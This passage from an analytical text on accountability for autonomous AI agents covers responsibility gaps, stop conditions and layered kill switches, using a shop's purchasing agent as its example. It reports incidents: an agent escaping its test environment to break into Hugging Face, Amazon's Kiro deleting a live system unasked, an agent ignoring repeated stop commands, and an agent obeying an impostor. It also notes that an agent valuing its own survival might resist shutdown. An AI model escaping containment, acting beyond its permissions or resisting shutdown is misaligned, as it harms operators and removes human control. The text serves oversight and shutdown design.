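The comparison is weaker when an operator has had no warning. A driver with epilepsy has a diagnosis, whereas a shop owner may have seen only a sales page. The chapter's answer is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. Drivers who run a red light are at fault even if they do not know the rule, because drivers have to know it. Similarly, anyone who gives a payment card to a purchasing agent ought to find out how such agents go wrong, and repeated orders after a restart are a known fault. Developers also have a role, which requires them to think harder than other engineers about possible harm because nobody can predict each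 decision their systems will make.

The claim that makers lack control can also be challenged, because makers and operators make many choices before the machine starts. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He called this "a different point", but his critics consider it close to the main one.

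*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026, during which an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed each one. However, OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. There is a responsibility gap only if one examines the actions and ignores these three decisions.

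The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen a harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a gap might arise when several add-on skills for an agent each pass a safety review, and the agent breaks a regulation only when it combines them. The people who assembled the agent could still have tested the combination, so the gap is narrower than it first appears.

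The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a disaster. If the purpose of blame is to prevent a repeat, a programmer may achieve that by fixing the defect, even if nobody is at fault. For the shop, a fix stops further orders but does not cover the cost of those already placed. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

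Making the agent itself bear consequences would not close the gap, because today's agents have nothing to lose. DeBardeleben considers whether designers could give an agent a strong interest in its own survival, but such an agent might be harder to stop because it could resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

### From power to duty

The replies to Matthias look for responsible people among those who built the agent or set it going. It is also possible to start from those who could have stopped it:

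1. An agent is causing harm, or is about to.
2. A party knows this and is able to stop the agent at reasonable cost.
3. A party in that position ought to act, even if it did not cause the problem.
4. If it does not act, it must therefore answer for its failure to do so.

Most people accept this reasoning in simple cases. If water is pouring into the flat below and the stop valve is in a neighbour's hallway, the neighbour ought to close it, whoever left the tap running. The third step is the disputed one, because some people think we owe strangers very little beyond not harming them, and many legal systems impose no general duty to rescue. That step is easier to accept for a company paid to process the orders than for a passer-by.

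Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the power to stop an agent can make a party responsible for what happens after it should have used that power. Suppose the agent starts misbehaving at ten in the evening. The owner wakes at one in the morning and asks the card issuer to cancel the token, but the issuer does nothing until eight. The agent has placed 36 orders worth $10,800 by one o'clock, and it places another 84 worth $25,200 by eight. The issuer is responsible for at most the $25,200. It is not responsible for the bug, the owner's decision to leave the agent unattended, or the first 36 orders.

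### A host that sees nothing

The argument does not apply to the cloud company as long as it knows nothing of the harm, so a company may prefer not to know. Hu and colleagues try to prevent this with an objective standard, which judges a party by the information it had or should reasonably have had, and by what a reasonably informed actor in its role would have foreseen. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping a safety assessment.

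Deciding what a role requires still takes judgement. Few customers would want a hosting company to read everything on their servers to check whether an agent is buying too much paper. It seems more reasonable to expect the host to provide a working address for complaints and read them. Once the owner reports the problem and asks for a shutdown, the host can no longer say it didn't know. A report from a stranger is harder to judge, because the stranger may be mistaken or a competitor who wants the shop offline.

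### A button and two seconds

Suppose the shop had paid an employee to watch the agent overnight, with a button that could block each order during the two seconds before it went through. The employee could in theory have stopped all 120 orders, but would have seen a line reading "printer paper, $300" and had no time to check the stockroom.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and, in practice, the people behind it.

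Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false information from a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

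Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, say that the person with the button would need to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. That person would also need time to consider this, and a power to refuse that the system enforces. In the shop's case, the job was useless, but a ten-minute delay and a display of the last twelve orders would have made it useful.

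Medsker and Virmani cite an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 as an example of a crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. By their account, the company's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect and deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed it to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve certain changes, which it had not extended to AI agents. The engineer could not have interrupted the deletion, but the company could have changed the rule at any time beforehand.

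### Ten parties who could each have acted

The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to divide responsibility among them. The Cambridge chapter illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not given the captain warning lights. This differs from a responsibility gap because several people were responsible.

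Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, accepts that responsibility for AI is often shared, but points out that how to divide it remains unclear. The parties may not know what each of them contributed, and some have an interest in misdescribing their part. He adds the problem of "many things", since a faulty sensor or old software may also have contributed.

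A party's failure to stop an agent is not excused by the fact that others could have stopped it too. Suppose ten parties all know about the duplicate orders, and any one of them could stop the orders. If a party would have had a duty to act had it been the only one, it still has that duty when the other nine do nothing. Otherwise, the more parties were able to prevent a harm, the less any of them would have to do so.

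A party may reasonably wait a few minutes if it has good reason to think that somebody else is already dealing with the problem, for example if a marketplace has phoned the owner and heard that the owner is shutting the agent down. It would also be a mistake for all ten parties to act at once, because the shop's server would be shut down, its card cancelled and its account blocked, and it might need days to recover. The parties would therefore do better to agree in advance who acts first, and who takes over if that party does not respond.

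Coeckelbergh stresses that the people affected can demand reasons. So the shop can ask each of the ten what it knew and why it waited, without first settling how much of the loss each one caused.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that a party must meet before it has to answer for not stopping an agent.

- **Authority.** The party has a right to intervene. A former contractor who still has a working password to the shop's server could stop the agent, but should call the owner instead of breaking in.
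- **Technical ability.** The party has a means of stopping the agent that works. A button connected to the wrong process does not count.
- **Knowledge.** The party knows about the harm, or would know if it did what its role reasonably requires.
- **Time.** There is enough time to understand the situation and act on it, which two seconds rarely allow.
- **Tolerable side effects.** Stopping the agent does not cause comparable harm. The model developer could end the duplicate orders by withdrawing its model from every customer, but nobody should expect it to.

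A party has a duty to stop the agent only if it meets all of these conditions. A party that fails to meet one may still have a smaller duty, such as passing on a warning. The table applies the conditions to the shop's case at 11 p.m., an hour after the trouble began.

| Party | Authority | Technical ability | Knowledge | Time | Tolerable side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Yes | Yes | No, the owner is asleep | Yes | Yes |
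| Marketplace | Probably, under its terms | Yes, for new orders | Partial: it sees the repetition but not the stockroom | Yes | Uncertain, as the orders may be genuine |
| Card issuer | Probably, under its contract | Yes, for payments on that card | Partial, for the same reason | Yes | Probably, if it asks the shop to confirm |
| Cloud company | On the shop's request, or under its terms | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain, as other programs may share the server |
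| Model developer | Yes, over its own service | Yes, until the shop switches models | Very little | Yes | Yes for cutting off one shop, no for withdrawing the model |
| Harness authors | No, over the shop's copy | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

At eleven o'clock no party clearly meets all five conditions, so nobody is to blame for what they failed to do then. This does not create Matthias's gap, because the owner can still be to blame for leaving an agent with a payment card and no spending limit at closing time, when the owner met every condition. The marketplace and the card issuer know enough to be suspicious and could easily message the owner, so it is reasonable to expect them to ask about the agent's activity before anyone expects them to block it.

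### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it to demand that humans stay in charge of decisions to use lethal force. It was popular partly because nobody had defined it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers could design for, based on philosophical work about when people control their own actions.

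They first argue that being present and able to influence part of a system is not enough, because the person may lack the information or options that matter, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Making a real difference to the outcome is also not enough if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can do. The employee with two seconds cannot respond properly and may also not understand what the system can do.

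They then propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

The shop's agent failed the tracking condition. Plenty of paper was already on its way, which gave the owner a good reason not to buy more, but the agent's behaviour did not change in response. A card limit would help because it would stop spending at a point the owner had chosen, even though the agent would still not take the owner's reason into account.

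The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, since the agent's actions can be traced at least to the owner who switched it on. The condition resembles Dignum's chain of responsibility, but it is a requirement on the design. It has a similar weakness, because it requires "at least one human" without specifying which one. A system could meet it while several people argue over who that human is.

The most useful part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is its distinction between control and watching. An owner may have meaningful control over an agent while asleep if the agent reliably keeps within the owner's limits, while an employee who watches the screen all night may have no control at all. The five conditions are still necessary when the agent stops tracking anyone's reasons and somebody has to intervene.

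### Mapping fault with the Operational Agency Graph

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method that courts could use after an AI system has caused harm. The method starts with three kinds of evidence about the system: the goal its makers built into it, which stands in for intent; its ability to predict results, which stands in for foresight; and its safety design, which indicates how much care its makers took. Courts would use this evidence to trace the harm back to human choices, without treating the AI system as a legal person.

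The next step is to draw the Operational Agency Graph, a diagram with one node for each person, company and AI agent, and arrows between them for commands, design choices and other influences. Each arrow has a label describing the influence and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, showing its legal significance. AI agents appear on the graph but cannot be liable.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The arrow from the developer is heavy because the developer rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance and installed a filter that was easy to get around. The arrow from the user is light, but it would also be heavy if the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The weights are judgements, which are easy to make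 in this example because all the facts support the same conclusion.

Mukherjee and Chang also apply the method to an accident in California in October 2023, when a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began pulling the taxi over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Other companies had specified that their cars come to a safe stop after a collision, so Mukherjee and Chang give most weight to Cruise's design. Nobody was in the driver's seat to stop the taxi, so only the people who had decided beforehand what it should do after a crash could have made it stay still.

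The graph works better for people who contributed to a harm than for people who failed to stop it. Its arrows stand for influence, command or action, and a card issuer that ignores an urgent call has not influenced, commanded or acted on the agent. A court could add an arrow for the omission, but it would first have to decide which omissions count, and the five conditions could help with that.

### Records that allow someone to intervene

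Hu and colleagues argue that responsible use of agents requires "explicit provenance", a record of how each component and party contributed to what the agent did. People should be able to measure each contribution from the record and trace it to a party. The record should also have "interventionability", meaning that the system produces it continuously, so that somebody can interrupt the agent and recover before the harm becomes irreversible. An owner who reads a perfect log at eight in the morning can learn how the 120 orders happened but is too late to prevent them.

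To test whether this is feasible, Hu and colleagues used monitors to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent would fail at its task. They tried this on four sets of test tasks, and the trained monitors did much better than chance. In the web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was six clicks in a row with no typing. This typically appeared 40 percent of the way through a run and carried an estimated failure risk of about 52 percent. A similar monitor might well have detected the same order going out every five minutes. But the experiments are preliminary, and they tested whether monitors could predict failed tasks, not whether a person who received the warning would have stopped the agent in time.

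The paper also offers a formula for dividing responsibility. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's relevant decisions were taken out:

contribution = Pr(harm) − Pr(harm without the party's decisions)

A party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose the harm is a loss of more than $1,000. With a $1,000 limit on the card, the shop would have lost $900, and without the bug it would have lost nothing. The owner's decision to set no limit and the harness authors' mistake therefore each have a contribution close to 1. If both parties could have foreseen the harm, they share the responsibility equally. This method is crude, but it does provide a way to divide responsibility.

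The formula works less well when preventing a harm takes more than one party. Suppose stopping an order requires the shop to cancel it and the marketplace to pull it from a queue, and neither does anything. If only one of them had acted, the order would still have gone through, so each party's failure to act has a contribution of zero. Both would escape responsibility, even though together they could have prevented the harm. The paper assigns any leftover responsibility to an "institutional layer" if that layer had the authority and capacity to close the gap through measures such as standards, monitoring or compensation. This is close to the argument from power to duty, but the paper applies it to institutions in general, when the obvious candidates are the shop and the marketplace.

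A more practical proposal in the same paper is for the parties to record their obligations, and the limits of their power to intervene, before anyone uses the agent. They would also rehearse their response to an incident. Large companies could write this into their contracts. A small shop is unlikely to persuade its card issuer to join a rehearsal, but it can at least find the issuer's emergency number.

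### Giving power away

If a company's blame depends on its power to stop an agent, the company can reduce its blame by giving up some of that power. A software firm might remove the remote off switch from its agent, or a hosting company might stop collecting the data that would reveal a problem. Each would then fail one of the five conditions, and the agent would be harder to stop. A similar worry applies to European product liability law, which can extend a manufacturer's liability for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control.

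The best reply is that keeping a power can be a duty. The driver with epilepsy cannot plead loss of control, because choosing to drive put control at risk. Similarly, a firm that removes an off switch to avoid blame is accountable for removing it. Mukherjee and Chang reason in the same way about agents that launch other agents without telling the user. The user cannot be blamed for failing to stop something the design hid, so responsibility moves to the developer who chose that design.

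The duty to keep the power to stop an agent has limits, because not every party should have every power. The volunteers who wrote the shop's harness could have built in a switch to shut down every copy of it. That would have helped on the night of the duplicate orders, but it would also have given them, and anyone who stole their password, control over thousands of other people's businesses. Leaving out such a switch is therefore not an evasion of responsibility. The duty to keep a power is strongest for a party that creates the risk and can hold the power safely, especially if nobody else is well placed to use it.

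In the shop's case, that party is the owner. An owner who goes to bed gives up most of the power to stop the agent until morning. A daily card limit would preserve some of that power overnight, and a phone alarm after the second identical order would preserve most of the rest, so being asleep is a poor excuse for an owner who set up neither.

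## Suspending and terminating an agent at each technical layer

A phone alarm after the second identical order would wake the owner at ten past ten, who would then have to know what to switch off. The options range from typing a command on the shop's server to cutting the electricity supply of a data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues sort such options into intervention levels, from the hardware and power that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners and several actions, some broader than others. At the network level, for example, the intervention owner can temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, someone can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions may cause more disruption to people who have nothing to do with the incident.

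In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) lists six places where somebody can halt a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of them leaves something else running or some effect in place. The table below applies both schemes to the shop, with separate rows for credentials and for the marketplace account. The speeds are rough estimates for someone who is awake and already has the right login or phone number.

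| Layer | Intervention owner | Action | Speed | What else it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model developer; the shop, for its own key | Revoke the key, or withdraw the model | Minutes | Everything else the shop runs on that key, or every customer of the model | The harness, and actions the model has already requested |
| Harness process | The shop | End the program | Seconds to minutes | Other agents in the same harness | Scheduled tasks, credentials, orders already placed |
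| Credentials | Whoever issued each one | Revoke it, or let it expire | The next time a service checks it | Anything else that uses the same credential | The agent, with its other credentials |
| Hosting server | Cloud company; the shop, through its account | Pause or switch off the server | Minutes | Every other program on the server | Copies elsewhere, orders already placed |
| Network | The shop, cloud company or internet provider | Block one address, or cut the connection | Seconds | Other traffic on the same route | The program, which may resume later |
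| Marketplace account | Marketplace | Hold orders, or suspend the account | Seconds, for new orders | The shop's genuine purchases | The agent, and purchases on other sites |
| Chips and power | Data centre or electricity company | Disconnect a chip or a building | Seconds to minutes | Possibly thousands of other customers | Orders already placed, and agents on other hardware |

### Model access

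A developer that sells access to its model can revoke the shop's API key, the credential that identifies the shop when its harness calls the model. The agent then receives no further decisions from that model, but Perez points out that the harness may still carry out instructions it received earlier. If the model had requested five orders in its last reply, the harness could place all five after the key stopped working.

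Withdrawing the model altogether is much less targeted. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. How much a stop harms bystanders therefore depends partly on which users the intervention owner can tell apart. In retail, trouble at one developer could similarly disrupt purchasing at many companies, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

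If a model developer revokes a shop's API key, parts of the shop's agent may keep running. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the thirty agents in their index let customers choose among models from different companies. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, each scheduled job and sub-agent can use a different model. One developer could therefore cut off the main agent while a scheduled job kept making purchases using another company's model.

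### The harness process and its server

The shop can end the harness process, the running copy of the agent's program, with one command. The operating system carries out a forced stop almost at once, whatever the program is doing. A requested restart can take longer because OpenClaw accepts no new work but by default gives active runs up to five minutes to finish. This makes sense for an agent halfway through moving files, but it gives the purchasing agent time to place one more order.

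The process may also restart after it is killed, because many servers have a service manager, a program that starts other programs and can start them again after they stop. OpenClaw's documentation describes a service manager starting a fresh copy of the harness after a restart. If the harness receives the same stop signal three times in five minutes, it displays a hint to check for another supervisor. If an owner kills the program but forgets the service manager, the agent may start again and the owner may find a new order five minutes later.

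Killing the process and letting it restart could repeat the original fault, which may have been a restart that lost the record of a purchase. The owner should read the log, or at least disable the ordering tool, before switching the agent back on.

Switching off the whole server stops a service manager on it from restarting the agent, but also takes down anything else there, such as the shop's website. Newer products can isolate the agent alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a platform, launched by NVIDIA in September 2026, that runs each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox, the platform can use separate hardware to quarantine it, which should work even if the agent's computer is no longer reliable.

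### Credentials and the marketplace account

Revoking a credential is often the narrowest way to stop an agent. For example, a card issuer can stop a shop's agent from spending without affecting the shop's stock records. How fast revocation works depends on the service that accepts the credential. Some services check with the issuer every time, so revocation takes effect at the next attempt. Others accept a token until the expiry time written into it, so a revoked token with six hours left may keep working for six hours.

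Short-lived tokens limit this problem. They also expire unless someone renews them, so an agent that nobody is watching loses its access. The shop loses that benefit if its harness renews the tokens automatically.

An agent that shares a person's credentials is harder to suspend on its own. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* and report that company agents usually run with the permissions of the employee who created them. If the purchasing agent used its owner's marketplace login, blocking that login would lock out the owner too. Giving the agent a separate login avoids this with little extra effort.

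The marketplace can suspend the account without knowing which model or harness the agent uses, even if the agent carries no identifier linking it to a developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

A marketplace can also reverse some of what the agent has done, because it can hold an order before the warehouse packs it. It can stop the agent only on its own site, however, so an agent with a login at a second marketplace can continue there.

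### Network, chips and power

The shop can add a rule to its server's firewall, the software that decides which connections to allow, that blocks the server from reaching the marketplace. The agent can still read the stock records, which may be all the owner wants until morning. Cutting the server's whole connection also ends the calls to the model, but may prevent the owner from logging in to find out what went wrong. In both cases the program stays on the server and may continue where it left off when the connection returns.

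Cutting the power is the easiest kind of stop to picture. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND on how to cut off a system locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks this would be almost impossible globally, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Perez warns that a power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. The shop could not unplug its server, which is in someone else's building and may run on a machine shared with other customers.

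Proposals to control chips mostly concern much larger dangers than a purchasing error. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on connections between chips among possible data-centre controls. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. A card token that expires works on the same principle, but with these chips a fault at the sender could shut down every chip that relied on it. Perez found no AI law or standard in force that provides for a halt at the chips, the servers or the power supply. Export controls govern who may acquire chips but not how the chips operate afterwards.

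### Matching the stop to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues stress that the right way to stop an agent depends on the incident. If a malicious person is misusing a commercial model, the options include blocking that person's IP address, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness and disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped a contained environment without the model deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the parties that control them.

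They suggest that anyone ordering a shutdown should ask where the incident originates, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify the result. The duplicate orders come from the shop's server, and the least disruptive way to stop them is probably a temporary freeze on the card. The owner can reach the card issuer through its emergency number, then watch the marketplace account for ten minutes to verify the stop, since an active fault would produce two more orders in that time. This check would miss a separate job that runs once an hour, so the owner should look again later.

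### Telling the agent to stop

The owner could also tell the agent to stop. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, tried this in February 2026 with an OpenClaw agent connected to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit within what the model can read. Compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

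At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what the agent was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which she told the agent she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

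An ordinary typed message is more input for the model, and if the model's next output is another deletion, the harness performs it. An enforced stop happens in conventional software outside the model. When the operating system ends a process or a card issuer declines a payment, the model's output doesn't affect the result.

A typed message can trigger an enforced stop if the harness intercepts it. OpenClaw's current documentation lists phrases that abort a running task when a user sends one alone as a message. Ignoring capitalization, all three of Yue's commands are on the list, and they may well have been added in response to her case. A longer message such as "please stop ordering so much paper" would presumably reach the model as ordinary text. Both kinds of message look the same to the user, so the shop should test a stop phrase on a harmless task before relying on it.

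An agent that readily obeys messages can be dangerous too. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. An enforced stop can require a password, but that may exclude the person who most needs to stop the agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account.

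Models also do not always comply with genuine instructions to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

### Why terminating is harder than suspending

The owner can suspend the agent's buying by blocking one thing it requires. If the card is frozen and there is no other way to pay, no paper can be bought for now, however many programs are still trying. To terminate the agent, the owner has to find and deal with everything that could act later.

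Copies of an agent are easy to overlook. An employee may have tested the agent on a laptop with the same key and login, and stopping the server does not stop that copy. Sub-agents are easier to stop if the harness tracks them. In OpenClaw, explicitly stopping a run also cancels the sub-agents it started and any that those sub-agents started, but it does not cancel unrelated runs or clear shared queues.

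Scheduled tasks remain after an agent is stopped because they are meant to start without anyone present. OpenClaw saves them in a database and reactivates them when the harness starts. An owner who stops the agent on Friday and restarts the harness on Monday to investigate could trigger the order scheduled for Monday.

Tokens and transactions are partly outside the shop's control, as Zhu and Wang's reservation example showed. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a set sequence because an abrupt halt can cause a chemical release. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies the order of the steps in a shutdown.

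The shop could use this order:

1. Freeze the card.
2. Turn off the scheduled tasks and the service manager, then end the program.
3. Save the logs and the order history.
4. Cancel any orders that the warehouse has not yet packed.
5. Revoke the agent's credentials, look for other copies, and delete the agent.

Freezing the card comes first because it limits the loss while the owner takes the other steps. Revoking the marketplace login comes late because the owner may need the login to cancel orders. Revoking every credential at once would stop the agent sooner, but the owner might then have to cancel 24 orders through customer service.

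### Four stops for the purchasing agent

Suppose again that the fault begins at 10 p.m. and nobody at the shop would normally notice until 8 a.m. Suppose also that the card token was issued just as the fault began, that marketplace staff suspend the account after 90 minutes, and that an automatic check leads the model developer to disable the API key after three hours. The table compares four stops, each used alone.

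| Stop | Time | Orders placed | Amount spent | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card token lapses after 60 minutes | 11:00 p.m. | 12 | $3,600 | The agent keeps trying to buy and may find a second card; nobody at the shop knows |
| Marketplace suspends the account | 11:30 p.m. | 18 | $5,400 | The agent may buy elsewhere; the shop cannot place genuine orders |
| Operator kills the process after two hours | Midnight | 24 | $7,200 | A schedule or service manager may restart the agent, which still has its credentials |
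| Developer cuts the API key | 1:00 a.m. | 36 | $10,800 | The harness keeps running and may switch to another model; the shop's other uses of the key fail |

The amounts differ only because the stops happen at different times. If all four took effect at 11 p.m., each would leave 12 orders and a bill of $3,600. Token expiry leaves the smallest bill here because it does not depend on anyone noticing the fault. The developer's three hours are probably optimistic, since one order every five minutes produces very little traffic and a company with many customers has no obvious reason to look at it.

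Each stop can also fail. If a service manager restarts the harness just after midnight and the fault returns, the agent can place another 96 orders by eight o'clock, bringing the total back to $36,000. The total also returns to $36,000 if the harness renews its own card token at eleven, or if it switches to another model at one o'clock and the fault continues.

The comparison changes if the shop can cancel orders. Suppose the warehouse packs each order two hours after receiving it, and the marketplace allows free cancellation until then. An owner who kills the process at midnight can start with the oldest order and cancel one a minute. The warehouse packs only one every five minutes, so the owner can cancel all 24 before they are packed, and the shop loses nothing.

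When the token expires at eleven, the agent has spent only half as much, but nobody is awake to cancel the orders. The warehouse has packed all 12 by one o'clock, and the shop is left with $3,600 worth of unwanted goods. With an alert at eleven, the owner could have cancelled all 12, so an automatic stop is much more useful if it also wakes the owner.

The marketplace could get the same result at 11:30 by holding the 18 orders until it had contacted the shop. But suspending the account alone might lock the owner out of the page for cancelling them.

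### Open model weights

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. If the shop ran such a model on its own server, the developer would have no API key to revoke. The developer could remove the download or publish a corrected version, but the shop's copy would keep working. The developer would also not receive the text passing through the model, so it could not notice the duplicate orders.

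Non-specialists can now use this option too, because OpenClaw's guided set-up for local models chooses a configuration to suit the operator's computer and checks that the model can use tools.

In Perez's list, the model provider typically controls both the model and the servers it runs on. When an operator downloads the weights, that control passes to the operator and to any company that hosts the operator's server. Some hosting companies also run open models for many customers and can cut off a single customer. The shop could then use the same model through another host, so the interruption might last only as long as it took to change an address and a key. Websites that distribute weights could block new downloads but could not recall copies already downloaded.

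This arrangement gives operators some security, since no developer can withdraw or alter their model overnight, as Anthropic had to do in June. But they also lose one of the few outside parties that could stop their agent. The loss is modest for the shop, because the card issuer and the marketplace can still refuse its orders, whichever model produced them. It matters more for an agent that only works with files on its operator's computer and needs no payments or outside accounts. If the operator cannot or will not stop that agent, hardly anyone else can, except by cutting off the electricity.

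### Stop functions in real products

The latest edition of the AI Agent Index covers products available at the end of 2025. In it, Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four autonomous products: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They also found that users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene while the agent was carrying out a task. A company that buys one of these products should ask the seller to demonstrate how to stop it.

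Even when a stop button is documented, the buyer still needs to know what it stops and whether anyone has tested it. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the thirty agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. According to the index's website, the AI Agent Index, only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

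Some companies may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues gave them four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the thirty offered substantive comments. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. This leaves out the information most useful for stopping an agent, since service managers, schedules and sub-agents all belong to the harness.

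Records of past incidents also suggest that stops are rare. Perez had language models from two companies classify about 1,400 cases of harm from a public database. The models found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational and economic harm, such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly lacked clear authority to act. The 80 percent figure may be somewhat too high because reports can omit that someone later switched the system off.

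People who manage agents inside companies worry about the same gap. "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" one of them asked Elsayed and Jones. Others feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them, especially where an agent can change records and nobody can undo the damage. Some companies now have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees with no technical training.

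Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 80 percent rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76 percent said the same of audit trails. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure counts only the top rating, so it can't be compared directly with the other two. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits when executives consider these controls critical.

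Before anything else, nearly all the practitioners wanted an inventory of agents with each one's owner, location and current status. For the shop, this could be a single page listing the server, the scheduled tasks, every credential and its issuer, and the phone numbers to call at night. The owner should keep a copy off the server.

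## Modifying an agent after deployment

Such a list goes out of date, because agents rarely stay as their operators set them up. In one month, the shop's employee might switch off a confirmation setting, the owner might connect a second supplier, the agent might save a note to itself, and the model developer might replace the model behind the name that the harness calls. The shop is least likely to notice the new model, because nothing on its server has changed.

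| Change | Who can make it | How the shop might learn of it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model under the same name | Model developer | An email, or odd behaviour | The developer restores the old model, or the shop selects an older version while one is on offer |
| A new version of the harness | The authors publish it and the shop installs it | Release notes | Reinstall the old version |
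| Instructions, tools or permissions | The shop | Its own records, if it keeps any | Restore the earlier text or setting |
| User settings | The employee, within limits the shop sets | The settings page | Change the setting back |
| Stored notes and skills | The agent, while it runs | A changed file, if somebody reads it | Delete the entry, or restore a saved copy |

A user can change an agent's autonomy with one click. If an employee turns off "ask before buying", for example, the agent can spend money without approval. Under IMDA's advice, such a change deserves a full review, however minor it looks. The EU AI Act has its own threshold, "substantial modification", for changes that bring new legal duties.

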